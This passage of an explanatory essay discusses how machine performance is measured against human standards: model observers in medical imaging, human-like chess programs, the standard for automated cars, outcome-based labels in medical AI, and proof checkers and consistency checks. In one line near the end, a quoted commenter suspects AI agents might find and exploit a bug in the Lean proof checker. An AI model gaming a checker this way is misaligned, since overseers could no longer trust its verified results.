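Here Δg is the difference between the average image with a lesion and the average image without one, and K is the covariance matrix, averaged over the two kinds of image. The observer scores each image by template matching, as the ideal observer does in white noise. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between its average scores with and without a lesion, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and

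SNR² = ΔgᵀK⁻¹Δg

No other observer that adds up weighted pixel values has a higher SNR. If the scores follow two bell curves of the same width, the SNR equals d′.

A two-pixel image can show how the template works. On scanner A, a lesion brightens the left pixel by 1 unit and leaves the right one unchanged. The noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. An observer that uses only the left pixel has an SNR of 1. The Hotelling observer subtracts 0.8 times the right pixel from the left one, which cancels much of the shared noise and raises the SNR to 1.67.

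On scanner B, the lesion brightens the left pixel by 1.3 units, and the noise in the two pixels is unrelated. The right pixel is useless, so the best possible SNR is 1.3. The Hotelling observer therefore performs better on scanner A.

To imitate a person, researchers limit the information available to the observer. The human visual system seems to have channels that each respond to a different range of detail, from coarse to fine. A channelized Hotelling observer passes the image through a few similar filters and then finds the best template for their outputs, so it misses anything the filters do not pick up. Suppose the two pixels are so small that the only relevant channel responds to their sum. Adding the pixels together keeps all the shared noise that the Hotelling observer would have cancelled, so the SNR is 0.53 for scanner A and 0.92 for scanner B, and the human-like observer ranks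 scanner B higher.

People often do worse still, so researchers add internal noise to the model's score until its results match theirs. With scanner B, the model has an SNR of 0.92 and gets 74% of two-interval choices right. If people get 68% right, the internal noise must have the same variance as the noise already in the score. With the same proportion of internal noise, the model predicts that people will get 60% right with scanner A.

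| Correct two-interval choices | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling observer | 88% | 82% |
| People, with the picture as it is | 60% | 68% |
| People, after the best processing | 80% | 74% |

For the last row, a program applies the Hotelling template and shows the result as a single large patch, so the eye's blur no longer matters. People then do better with scanner A. Someone who had chosen by testing people on unprocessed pictures would have bought scanner B, and no later software could have supplied the information scanner B failed to record. But if the hospital has to show the pictures unprocessed, scanner B is the right choice.

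Changes to an image can also affect people and ideal observers differently. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) tested an ideal observer and eight people on the same images. A filter lowered the ideal observer's signal-to-noise ratio only from 4.26 to 4.07, while larger pixels lowered it to 1.26. The human results did not always follow the same pattern.

The name "channelized Hotelling observer" can be misleading, because not all channels imitate human vision. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels has a covariance matrix with about 268 million entries, which is hard to estimate and invert. Ten channels reduce this to 100 entries. Zhou's channels are "efficient" ones, which keep nearly all the useful information in a few numbers and so approximate an ideal observer. Channels that imitate the eye are designed to discard information. A high score from a channelized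 Hotelling observer may therefore be a poor guide to what a radiologist will see.

*The equivalence of a human observer and an ideal observer* (He, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) proposes that a well-trained reader behaves like an ideal observer of whatever information is left after the display, the eye and the brain have degraded the image. This is a convenient way to summarise a reader's performance, but it doesn't show where the information was lost, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to buy a better screen or train its readers.

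### Where the rule breaks down

Whether a part is hardware or software is only a rough guide to who uses the output. A camera's pinhole is hardware, but people may look at the camera's pictures directly. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, simulated such a camera. A small pinhole lets in few photons and gives a noisy picture, while a large one gives a blurred picture. Four volunteers searched the pictures for a lesion and did best when the pinhole was about as wide as the lesion. An ideal observer might have done best with a different size, because it can use a blurred picture better than people can.

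The channelized Hotelling observer could not stand in for these volunteers because it only handles lesions in a known place. Lin and Gifford used a visual search observer, which first picks out suspicious spots and then examines each one. The basic version did not predict the human results accurately, but it did better when the two stages used different image features. However, four volunteers from a university are a small sample, and a model that predicts their results well may not predict those of radiologists.

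Readers also differ in skill. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a trainee 70%, a model fitted to their average describes neither, so a hospital that wants a display for its trainees needs a model fitted to trainees.

A human-like observer may also fail when the task changes. *Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) discusses tasks in which the reader must detect a lesion and measure something about it. Researchers have used human-like observers for such tasks after checking them against people only on other tasks, or not at all. *SPASHT* (2025) is more cautious. It uses a channelized Hotelling observer to test a method for enhancing heart scans, and cites earlier evidence that this kind of observer matches people at detecting heart defects at a known location. It also presents the test as an early stage of evaluation.

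Some newer model observers are neural networks. The one in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) matched human readers to within 0.1 in the proportion of correct answers, even for some target sizes that were not in its training data. A network within that margin could still rank two methods in the wrong order. If people get 90% right with one method and 81% with the other, the second nearly doubles their errors, but the difference is less than 0.1. The 2021 paper also warns that an AI observer should be designed and validated independently of the AI method it evaluates, because it might otherwise share the method's errors and fail to penalise them.

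Even when people are the users, their opinion of an image is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of ordinary CT scans with low-dose scans reconstructed by AI, in patients with tumours that had spread to the liver. The AI images received higher quality scores, and the tumours stood out better from the noise by a standard measure (4.2 against 3.5), but readers detected significantly fewer of them. In an MRI example from the same paper, a conventional image from a very fast scan was so obviously poor that a radiologist would have known not to trust it, whereas the AI version looked fine but had lost the lesion.

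Developers do not always follow the rule. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review, found 84 studies that measured how closely an AI image matched a reference and 57 that tested human readers. It found none that used a model observer, although its search terms were not designed to find them. The measures of closeness agreed only partly with radiologists' assessments. In one of the better tests, two radiologists read two-minute brain scans made with the help of machine learning and ten-minute scans of the same patients. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases, although they found the fast scans noisier. This agreement is reassuring, but it would not reveal a lesion that both radiologists missed.

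The rule's answer changes again when an AI reads the scan before a person does, as in some trials of breast screening. Suppose the hospital in the example above cannot process its pictures and has chosen scanner B for its radiologists. If it then hands the reading to a program that works like the Hotelling observer, scanner A becomes the better choice. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) offers a measure suited to this case, which estimates how much information about a task a given class of observers, such as a type of neural network, can extract from an image.

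The program could work from the raw measurements while the radiologist looks at a processed image. But if the radiologist has to confirm what the program finds, the lesion must also be visible in the processed image. Otherwise, the radiologist can only accept or overrule the program's finding without checking it.

### Chess programs that make human mistakes

A chess player who wants the best move can get it from a program such as Stockfish, which is far stronger than any person. A player who wants practice needs an opponent of a similar level, which chess websites usually provide by limiting how many moves ahead a strong program can search.

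McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether limiting a chess program's skill makes it play like a weaker person. They took positions from games on the website Lichess and counted how often 15 limited versions of Stockfish chose the move the person had played. The versions matched 33–41% of the moves, and all matched strong players better than weak ones. The best way to predict a weak player's move with Stockfish was usually to use its strongest version, so lowering the program's skill did not give it human weaknesses.

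They then built Maia, a program whose target is the move a human would make. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learned from human games instead of by playing against itself. It has nine versions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games. Maia does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse. At its best, Maia predicted about 53% of human moves, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than the other programs did.

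*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia predicted 51.6%. No program can get close to 100%, because players of the same level choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues used the same network design in Leela, where the target was to win. Leela gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The same design can therefore be used to predict human moves or to win, depending on what it learns from.

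The program that best predicts human moves may not be the best practice partner. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in some position and the other 40% blunder. A program that always plays the most common move never blunders there, while one that plays each move as often as people do blunders 40% of the time. The second program predicts fewer moves correctly but gives more realistic practice. It even reproduces random slips, which would be pointless in almost any other use.

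Maia also shares some specifically human habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia's moves for biases that earlier writers had documented in chess players, and found most of them. One exception was the tendency to overlook retreats, since Maia moved pieces backwards at least as often as Leela did.

The most useful program for teaching both predicts the move a person would make and identifies the right one. According to the University of Toronto, Maia can identify the mistakes that a player should work on. But a program that only predicts human moves can't determine which of them are mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish for this, and defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They then trained a separate network to predict when people would blunder. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes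 a website that also combines the two, showing predictions of human moves alongside a conventional program's evaluation.

A tutor would ideally know its student's habits. *Matilda* (2026) reports that an early method of adapting Maia to a single person needed at least 5,000 of that person's games. A newer method, Maia4All, needs about 20. Human-like programs can also stand in for people in experiments, much as model observers do. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) pairs strong programs with a weak version of Maia to study how they can work with a less skilled partner. The objectively best move may be a bad choice if the partner won't know how to follow it up.

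A program for training radiologists could use a similar model of typical misses to choose practice films, but a program that diagnoses patients should not make those misses itself, however well it can predict them.

### The careful and competent driver

Pedestrians and other drivers have no choice but to rely on automated cars. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for these cars. The principles must aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average ones, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

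The United Nations (UN) uses almost the same standard. UN Regulation 185, which covers fully autonomous cars, buses and goods vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UN adopted it on 24 June 2026 as part of its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

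In the same month, the UK government published draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act would allow a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver, but the draft proposes one equal to it. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

A regulator can turn this imagined driver into a test in two ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) shows that the UK has asked for the UN's guidance to recognise both. One way is to specify a reference driver, a simple model with a fixed reaction time and braking strength. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, includes such a model.

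Suppose the reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. At 72 km/h, the car travels 24 metres before the brakes go on and another 27 metres before it stops, or 51 metres in all. A distracted driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 77 metres. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 31 metres.

If a child steps out 60 metres ahead, the reference driver stops in time and the distracted driver hits the child at about 57 km/h. A machine that hits the child therefore fails the test, even if many real drivers would have done the same. If the child steps out 40 metres ahead, the reference driver also hits the child, at about 46 km/h, so a machine that does the same passes, even though a machine with fast reactions could have stopped. The reference driver has human reflexes but not the lapses of real drivers, so it falls between the average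 driver and the ideal observer.

The other approach is to list what good drivers do. The UK draft does this with principles on controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

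Inspectors can check a car's behaviour before it goes on sale, whereas crash rates take millions of miles to measure. The UK government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. They may not be, because a car can signal correctly and keep its distance but still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Checklists based on good human driving may leave out mistakes that almost no person would make.

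The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because some people drive while drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose 95% of driving is careful and leads to one crash per million miles, while the other 5% leads to 20. The average is 1.95 crashes per million miles, so a fleet that only matched the careful drivers would cut crashes by about half.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, according to research cited in the consultation. This suggests that a standard based on the average driver would be too easy for the best systems. The research doesn't directly compare them with careful drivers, and other companies' cars may be less safe.

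Some respondents to an earlier UK call for evidence thought that even the careful and competent driver was too low a standard, given what the machines can do. A car may have radar that works in fog, or cameras that point in every direction at once. If it hits a pedestrian whom its radar detected but no human driver could have seen, it would be excused under a purely human standard, but not under one based on an ideal observer with access to the car's sensor data.

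The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. It also argues that stricter British rules would go beyond the UN's and delay cars that could already save lives. The delay is a serious concern if the cars are as safe as hoped. The argument about measurement is weaker, at least for simple emergencies like the child 40 metres ahead, because a regulator could replace the reference driver's reaction time and field of view with the car's own. It is much harder to calculate the best response to a driver hesitating at a junction.

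Judging a car only by what its own sensors can detect would create a different problem, because it would excuse a manufacturer for fitting bad ones. If a bad camera cannot make out a cyclist at dusk, even an ideal observer of its pictures will miss a cyclist whom a careful driver would have seen. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring a car to do at least as well as a careful and competent driver, and by also counting as a failure any collision that its sensors gave it time to avoid.

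Other road users still need to predict what the car will do. One respondent to the call for evidence warned that overly cautious automated cars might provoke people to drive aggressively. But a car can detect more than a person does without driving in an unfamiliar way. If its radar picks up a stopped vehicle that the driver behind cannot see, the car can brake early and gently, which gives that driver more time to react.

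## Using outcomes and measurements in place of human judgement

Developers need correct answers to measure a machine's accuracy, and the cheapest source is usually people. Their answers become a problem when the machine is more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 films out of 1,000 show a tumour, and the test treats one radiologist's readings as correct. The radiologist finds 74 of the tumours and raises no false alarms. A machine that finds all 100 tumours with no false alarms disagrees with the radiologist on 26 films, so it scores 97.4% and appears to raise 26 false alarms. A machine that copies the radiologist's readings scores 100%. A machine that finds the same 74 tumours but wrongly reports tumours in 26 healthy patients also scores 97.4%, so the test cannot distinguish it from the perfect machine.

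Researchers still test new medical systems by how closely they agree with doctors. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) describes a small network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, and scores it by its agreement with radiologists. On X-rays from a Bangladeshi hospital, the network agreed with individual radiologists less than they agreed with each other. This test can show whether the network grades knees roughly as radiologists do, but not whether it grades them better.

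### Better sources of labels

One reader's labels reflect that reader's lapses, habits and choice of criterion. A panel's majority vote removes much of this but keeps the errors its members share.

To correct shared errors, a developer can give the readers more information than the machine will get. A radiologist could label a chest X-ray after looking at a CT scan of the same patient, much as ImageNet's annotators identified a snake by tracing the photograph to the biologist in Utah. But the readers still have to interpret the CT scan, and they may all misread that too.

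A later outcome depends less on interpretation. If a patient has a large lung tumour a year after an apparently clear X-ray, the reader may have missed it. But the tumour may also have started to grow after the X-ray, and then a correct reading would be wrongly labelled a miss. A physical measurement taken in the same week as the X-ray, such as a biopsy, avoids this problem. Someone still has to examine the tissue under a microscope, so biopsies reduce the role of human judgement but don't remove it.

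Labels from these better sources can record facts that the X-ray doesn't show. If a tumour leaves no trace on the film, no machine can learn to find it from the film, and the miss is part of the Bayes error. These labels are still right for training, because the machine learns from them how likely a tumour is given what the film shows.

A physical measurement is not always the best source. No instrument measures pain, for example. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, Kelli Allen, who studies arthritis pain, says that X-rays will never match pain perfectly, however doctors score them. She considers patients' own reports the best guide.

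### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and came from studies of white British people. The grades are a poor guide to pain. Some people with a grade of 0 are in severe pain, and some with a grade of 4 have none. Black patients in the United States report much more pain than white patients with the same grade. Researchers have tended to attribute these differences to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

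In 2021, Emma Pierson, David Cutler and three colleagues tested another explanation, which is that X-rays show causes of pain that the grades leave out. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study, to train a network on 25,049 observations of knees. Its main task was to predict the pain score that the patient had reported for each knee, from 0 for the worst pain to 100 for none. The training penalty was

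(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ(feature − predicted feature)²

The features are 19 things radiologists had recorded about each knee, including its grade, and λ sets their weight. Radiologists' judgements therefore helped the network learn what to detect, but its main target was patients' reports, and once trained it needed only the X-ray.

The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could explain. Among 1,295 patients whom the network had not seen, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. The researchers fitted the equation

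pain score = a + b × (1 for Black patients, 0 for others) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between patients whose knees are rated equally severe. It was 9.7 points using the radiologists' grades and 6.1 points using the network's predictions. The predictions explained 43% of the total gap (95% confidence interval 33–56%), 4.7 times as much as the grades did. They also explained more of the gaps by income and education.

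| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| People without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network still explained the gaps better when the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels to match the five grades, so its advantage does not come from using a finer scale. It put only 49% of knees at the level the radiologists had chosen. All 19 recorded features together explained 73% of the variation in its predictions. The network had apparently detected something that radiologists do not record, but the researchers could not identify it.

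The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, so its predictions are more useful for comparing groups than for judging a single patient. Pierson and colleagues estimate that using its predictions in place of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

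Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, repeated the idea with low-resolution pictures of single knees. Their network explained 14% of the variation in pain. One of the versions they trained to answer yes or no flagged 56% of the 710 knees that had a grade of 0 but caused substantial pain. However, a version with a slightly different cut-off for pain also flagged 39% of the knees below that cut-off, so the 56% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The network identified only 15% of the 88 knees that had a grade of 4 but caused little pain.

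Hill and colleagues used the same American dataset, so their results do not show that the method works for other patients. *Nomograms Based on X-Ray Radiomics for Predicting Pain Progression in Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) extends the approach to forecasting how pain will develop. Finding out whether such predictions help patients would require a trial in which surgeons use them.

### Learning from doctors' decisions

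Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of Pierson's co-authors, had already argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that medical AI often learns from the wrong labels. They warn that because health data measure both the inputs (x) and the outcome to be predicted (y) imperfectly, algorithms can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement.

The outcomes (y) are incomplete because a diagnosis enters the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor suspects the disease, orders a test and writes down the result. If the doctor sends a patient home with an undetected heart attack, the record shows no heart attack. The inputs (x) also contain doctors' decisions. An order for a heart test is a sign that a doctor was already worried, so an algorithm can predict heart attacks from the order alone. It will then do well on old records but add little to what the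 doctor knew, and it will fail for patients whose heart attacks nobody suspected.

An algorithm can magnify a human error. Suppose men and women with a certain kind of chest pain have the same risk of a heart attack, but doctors test 55% of the men and 45% of the women. An algorithm that learns from these decisions and always gives the more common answer will recommend a test for every man and for none of the women.

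Obermeyer (2023) made the same argument in a talk about acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. To train an AI to detect it, developers must choose a variable to predict, and they usually choose a doctor's opinion. The AI then learns to automate human judgement, along with its bias and error. Obermeyer prefers to train AI on test results, such as whether an examination with a catheter finds blocked arteries, so that it can learn "from nature, not humans".

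Developers who try to exclude human judgement can easily let it back in by accident. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning*, published in 2026, describes a system that predicts who will have knee surgery. Its developers left out the Kellgren–Lawrence grade so that the system would not depend on expert assessment. But surgery is itself a decision by doctors and patients. In Pierson's data, Black patients had about 22% lower odds of having had knee surgery, despite their greater pain. A forecast that learns this pattern may help a hospital plan how many operating rooms it needs, but it's a bad guide to who needs an operation. In *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Mullainathan describes the general mistake of using a prediction that is valid for one decision to guide another.

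### Patients whose outcome nobody knows

Training on test results has its own fault, because doctors choose whom to test. Mullainathan calls this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same kind of faint spot on a chest X-ray. Of these, 200 are coughing up blood, and half of those 200 have a tumour. Only 5% of the other 800 have one. Doctors send all of the 200 for a biopsy and none of the others. The machine's only input is the X-rays.

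| Labels used for training | Tumours recorded | Risk the machine learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsied patients only | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| All patients, with "no biopsy" counted as "no tumour" | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| The true state of all patients | 140 of 1,000 | 14% |

Every biopsy result is correct, but neither way of labelling the patients gives the right risk. A machine trained only on the biopsied patients would greatly overestimate the danger of such spots. Counting everyone else as healthy would teach it the doctors' error, because 40 of those people have tumours. Adding the cough to the machine's inputs would not solve the problem, because nobody has biopsied a patient without a cough.

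Unequal testing can also make one group look healthier than it is. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found that doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. Suppose two groups each have 50 strokes per 1,000 patients, and doctors miss 5 in one group and 10 in the other. An algorithm trained on the diagnoses will estimate the risk at 4.5% in the first group and 4% in the second, although the true risk is 5% in both. If doctors then use the algorithm to decide whom to test, they will test the second group even less.

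Philip and Ozkaya could count the missed strokes because later records can reveal that a patient had one. Following up untested patients through later records is often the only practical remedy, since few people would agree to a random biopsy. It also helps to show whether a machine or a doctor was right about an untested patient. When the machine rates the patient as high-risk, it may have detected something the doctor missed, or the doctor may have known something that the records leave out, such as the cough.

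### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Even if a developer has outcome data for everyone, the outcome measured may not be the one that matters. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give the example of algorithms that predict medical costs or hospital stays as a substitute for medical need. If two people are equally ill but one has trouble getting to a clinic, that person's care costs less, so they appear healthier. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study that found using health costs this way can disadvantage Black patients.

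Records can also be wrong about simple physical facts. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses Leads to Large Amounts of Misidentification* describes a check of patients with billing codes for a hernia. Of the 28,600 patients whose scans were available, only 36% had a hernia. A machine that read the scans perfectly would disagree with the codes for nearly two-thirds of these patients.

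Treatment can also hide what would have happened without it. If doctors recognise the patients most likely to have a heart attack and treat them successfully, those patients have few heart attacks. An algorithm trained on their outcomes may rate them as low-risk and recommend against the treatment that kept them well.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

One way to test a machine without relying on human readings is to randomly assign patients to care with or without it and see who becomes ill. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report such a trial, with about 106,000 Swedish women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether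 one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Among women with extremely dense breasts, it found 71.1% and 60%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI.

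The percentages of cancers found depend on counting the cancers that screening missed, known as interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12% fewer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

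The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, so readers can estimate the numbers of cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women gained time. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. If all 76 had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, no woman would have been better off, but the share of cancers found at screening would still have risen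 to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

This is why interval cancers are the better test. These are cancers that screening did not catch but that were diagnosed later, often because they caused symptoms. They also reveal mistakes that the AI and the radiologists share, which comparing their readings would miss. Some start after the screening, so no reader could have found them. Random assignment should spread these evenly between the two groups, so they make a real difference harder to detect but don't favour either group.

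The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded narrowly, because the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. This is useful because the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached a more advanced size or spread (38 against 48), but the numbers are small. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12% in the interval cancer rate.

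### Signals that people cannot see

A machine that learns from outcomes can use anything in an image that helps predict them, including things that people cannot see and may not want it to use. Race is the best-known example. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured the probability that a network rates a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a random patient from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The results were 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

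The researchers found no obvious clue that explained how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. The networks still recognised race after a filter removed all the anatomy that a person could make out. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole. A developer therefore can't remove the signal by cropping or blurring the images a little.

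Later results vary by type of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were worse and did not carry over well to another institution. The study concludes that the networks relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. In contrast, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that algorithms can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

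Race is one of many such signals. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting them, lists several. Some networks recognised a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Their answers matched correct labels, but such a network could miss patients who have not yet been treated. In another case, the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that when developers build several systems on one pre-trained model, its shortcuts can spread to all of them.

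Hidden signals also complicate the knee study. A network that only recognised race and gave every patient the average pain score for their racial group would explain the whole racial gap in pain without using any information about arthritis. Pierson and colleagues showed that their network's predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, so it had learned more than race. But recognising race may still have contributed to the 43%.

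In a more informative experiment, they trained a network on data that included no Black patients, so it could hardly have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers attribute this difference to the more varied training data, though the networks' ability to recognise race could account for part of it.

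Greater accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a machine should use such a signal. In the stroke example, an algorithm that can recognise the two groups predicts the recorded diagnoses more accurately by giving the second group a lower risk. This gain comes entirely from the doctors' unequal testing and would disappear if the labels included the missed strokes.

Better labels would not remove the problem in the knee example, because Black patients really do report more pain and race helps to predict it. A health service estimating how many pain clinics a city needs might reasonably use every available signal, but a surgeon has to decide whether a new knee would relieve a particular patient's pain. If the network predicts severe pain only because it has detected the patient's race, the prediction is not evidence of damage in the knee, and the operation may not help. The 2026 system for forecasting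 knee surgery lists race among its inputs, so a surgeon can see that race is used and object, but a network that reads race from the X-ray could use it without the surgeon or the developer knowing.

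## When neither people nor measurements can settle the answer

A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but no such test exists for a forecast about the year 2060 or a plan too complicated for anyone to follow its side effects. Developers can still check some of these forecasts and plans without relying on human opinion or waiting for an outcome.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has the clearest standard of accuracy. A mathematician can write a statement and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. It rejects a faulty argument even if people find it persuasive. An AI that learns from the checker's results gains nothing by pleasing people, and it can prove a statement that everyone believed was false.

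In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that for some number c above 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers had derived many other results from it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An AI trained to agree with those researchers might well have learned to treat the hypothesis as a safe assumption.

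Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but with a Lean proof available he thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, which help people understand why the result holds, something a proof checker does not do.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Refuting the hypothesis requires showing that for every c above 0, some method needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. If someone wrote "for some c" by mistake, the statement would be trivial, because trying every assignment already takes fewer than 2^(2n) steps when n is large, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The commentator thezvi warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Lean proofs did not guarantee that all ten results proved what they claimed. In the comments on another of Fortnow's posts, Computational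 Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader considered a wrongly written statement a more likely problem than a bug in Lean, while another suspected that a swarm of AI agents might find and exploit such a bug.

Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so a proof checker greatly reduces how much people have to check. But few questions outside mathematics and software have a formal statement to prove.

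### Answers that contradict each other

Without a proof, a developer can ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for systems that outperform the people testing them at a task. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should also give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, the developer can tell before the tournament begins that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

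In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure a contradiction by how much a bettor could earn from it. Suppose a model gives the Democrat and the Republican in an election each a 60% chance of winning. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins costs 60 cents. A bettor who sells one ticket for each candidate takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least 20 cents whoever wins. The two chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one forecast is at least 10 percentage points too high, but the check does not show which one.

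Making contradictory forecasts consistent may hardly improve their accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports 90% for the Democrat and 10% for the Republican. Lowering both forecasts from 60% to 50% makes them consistent, but it moves the forecast for the Democrat further from the right figure. The sum of the two squared errors falls only from 0.34 to 0.32.

Systematic errors can be consistent with each other. A radiologist who underestimates the size of every nodule by 3 mm still ranks them correctly and gets the differences between them right. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts contain no contradiction for a bettor to profit from.

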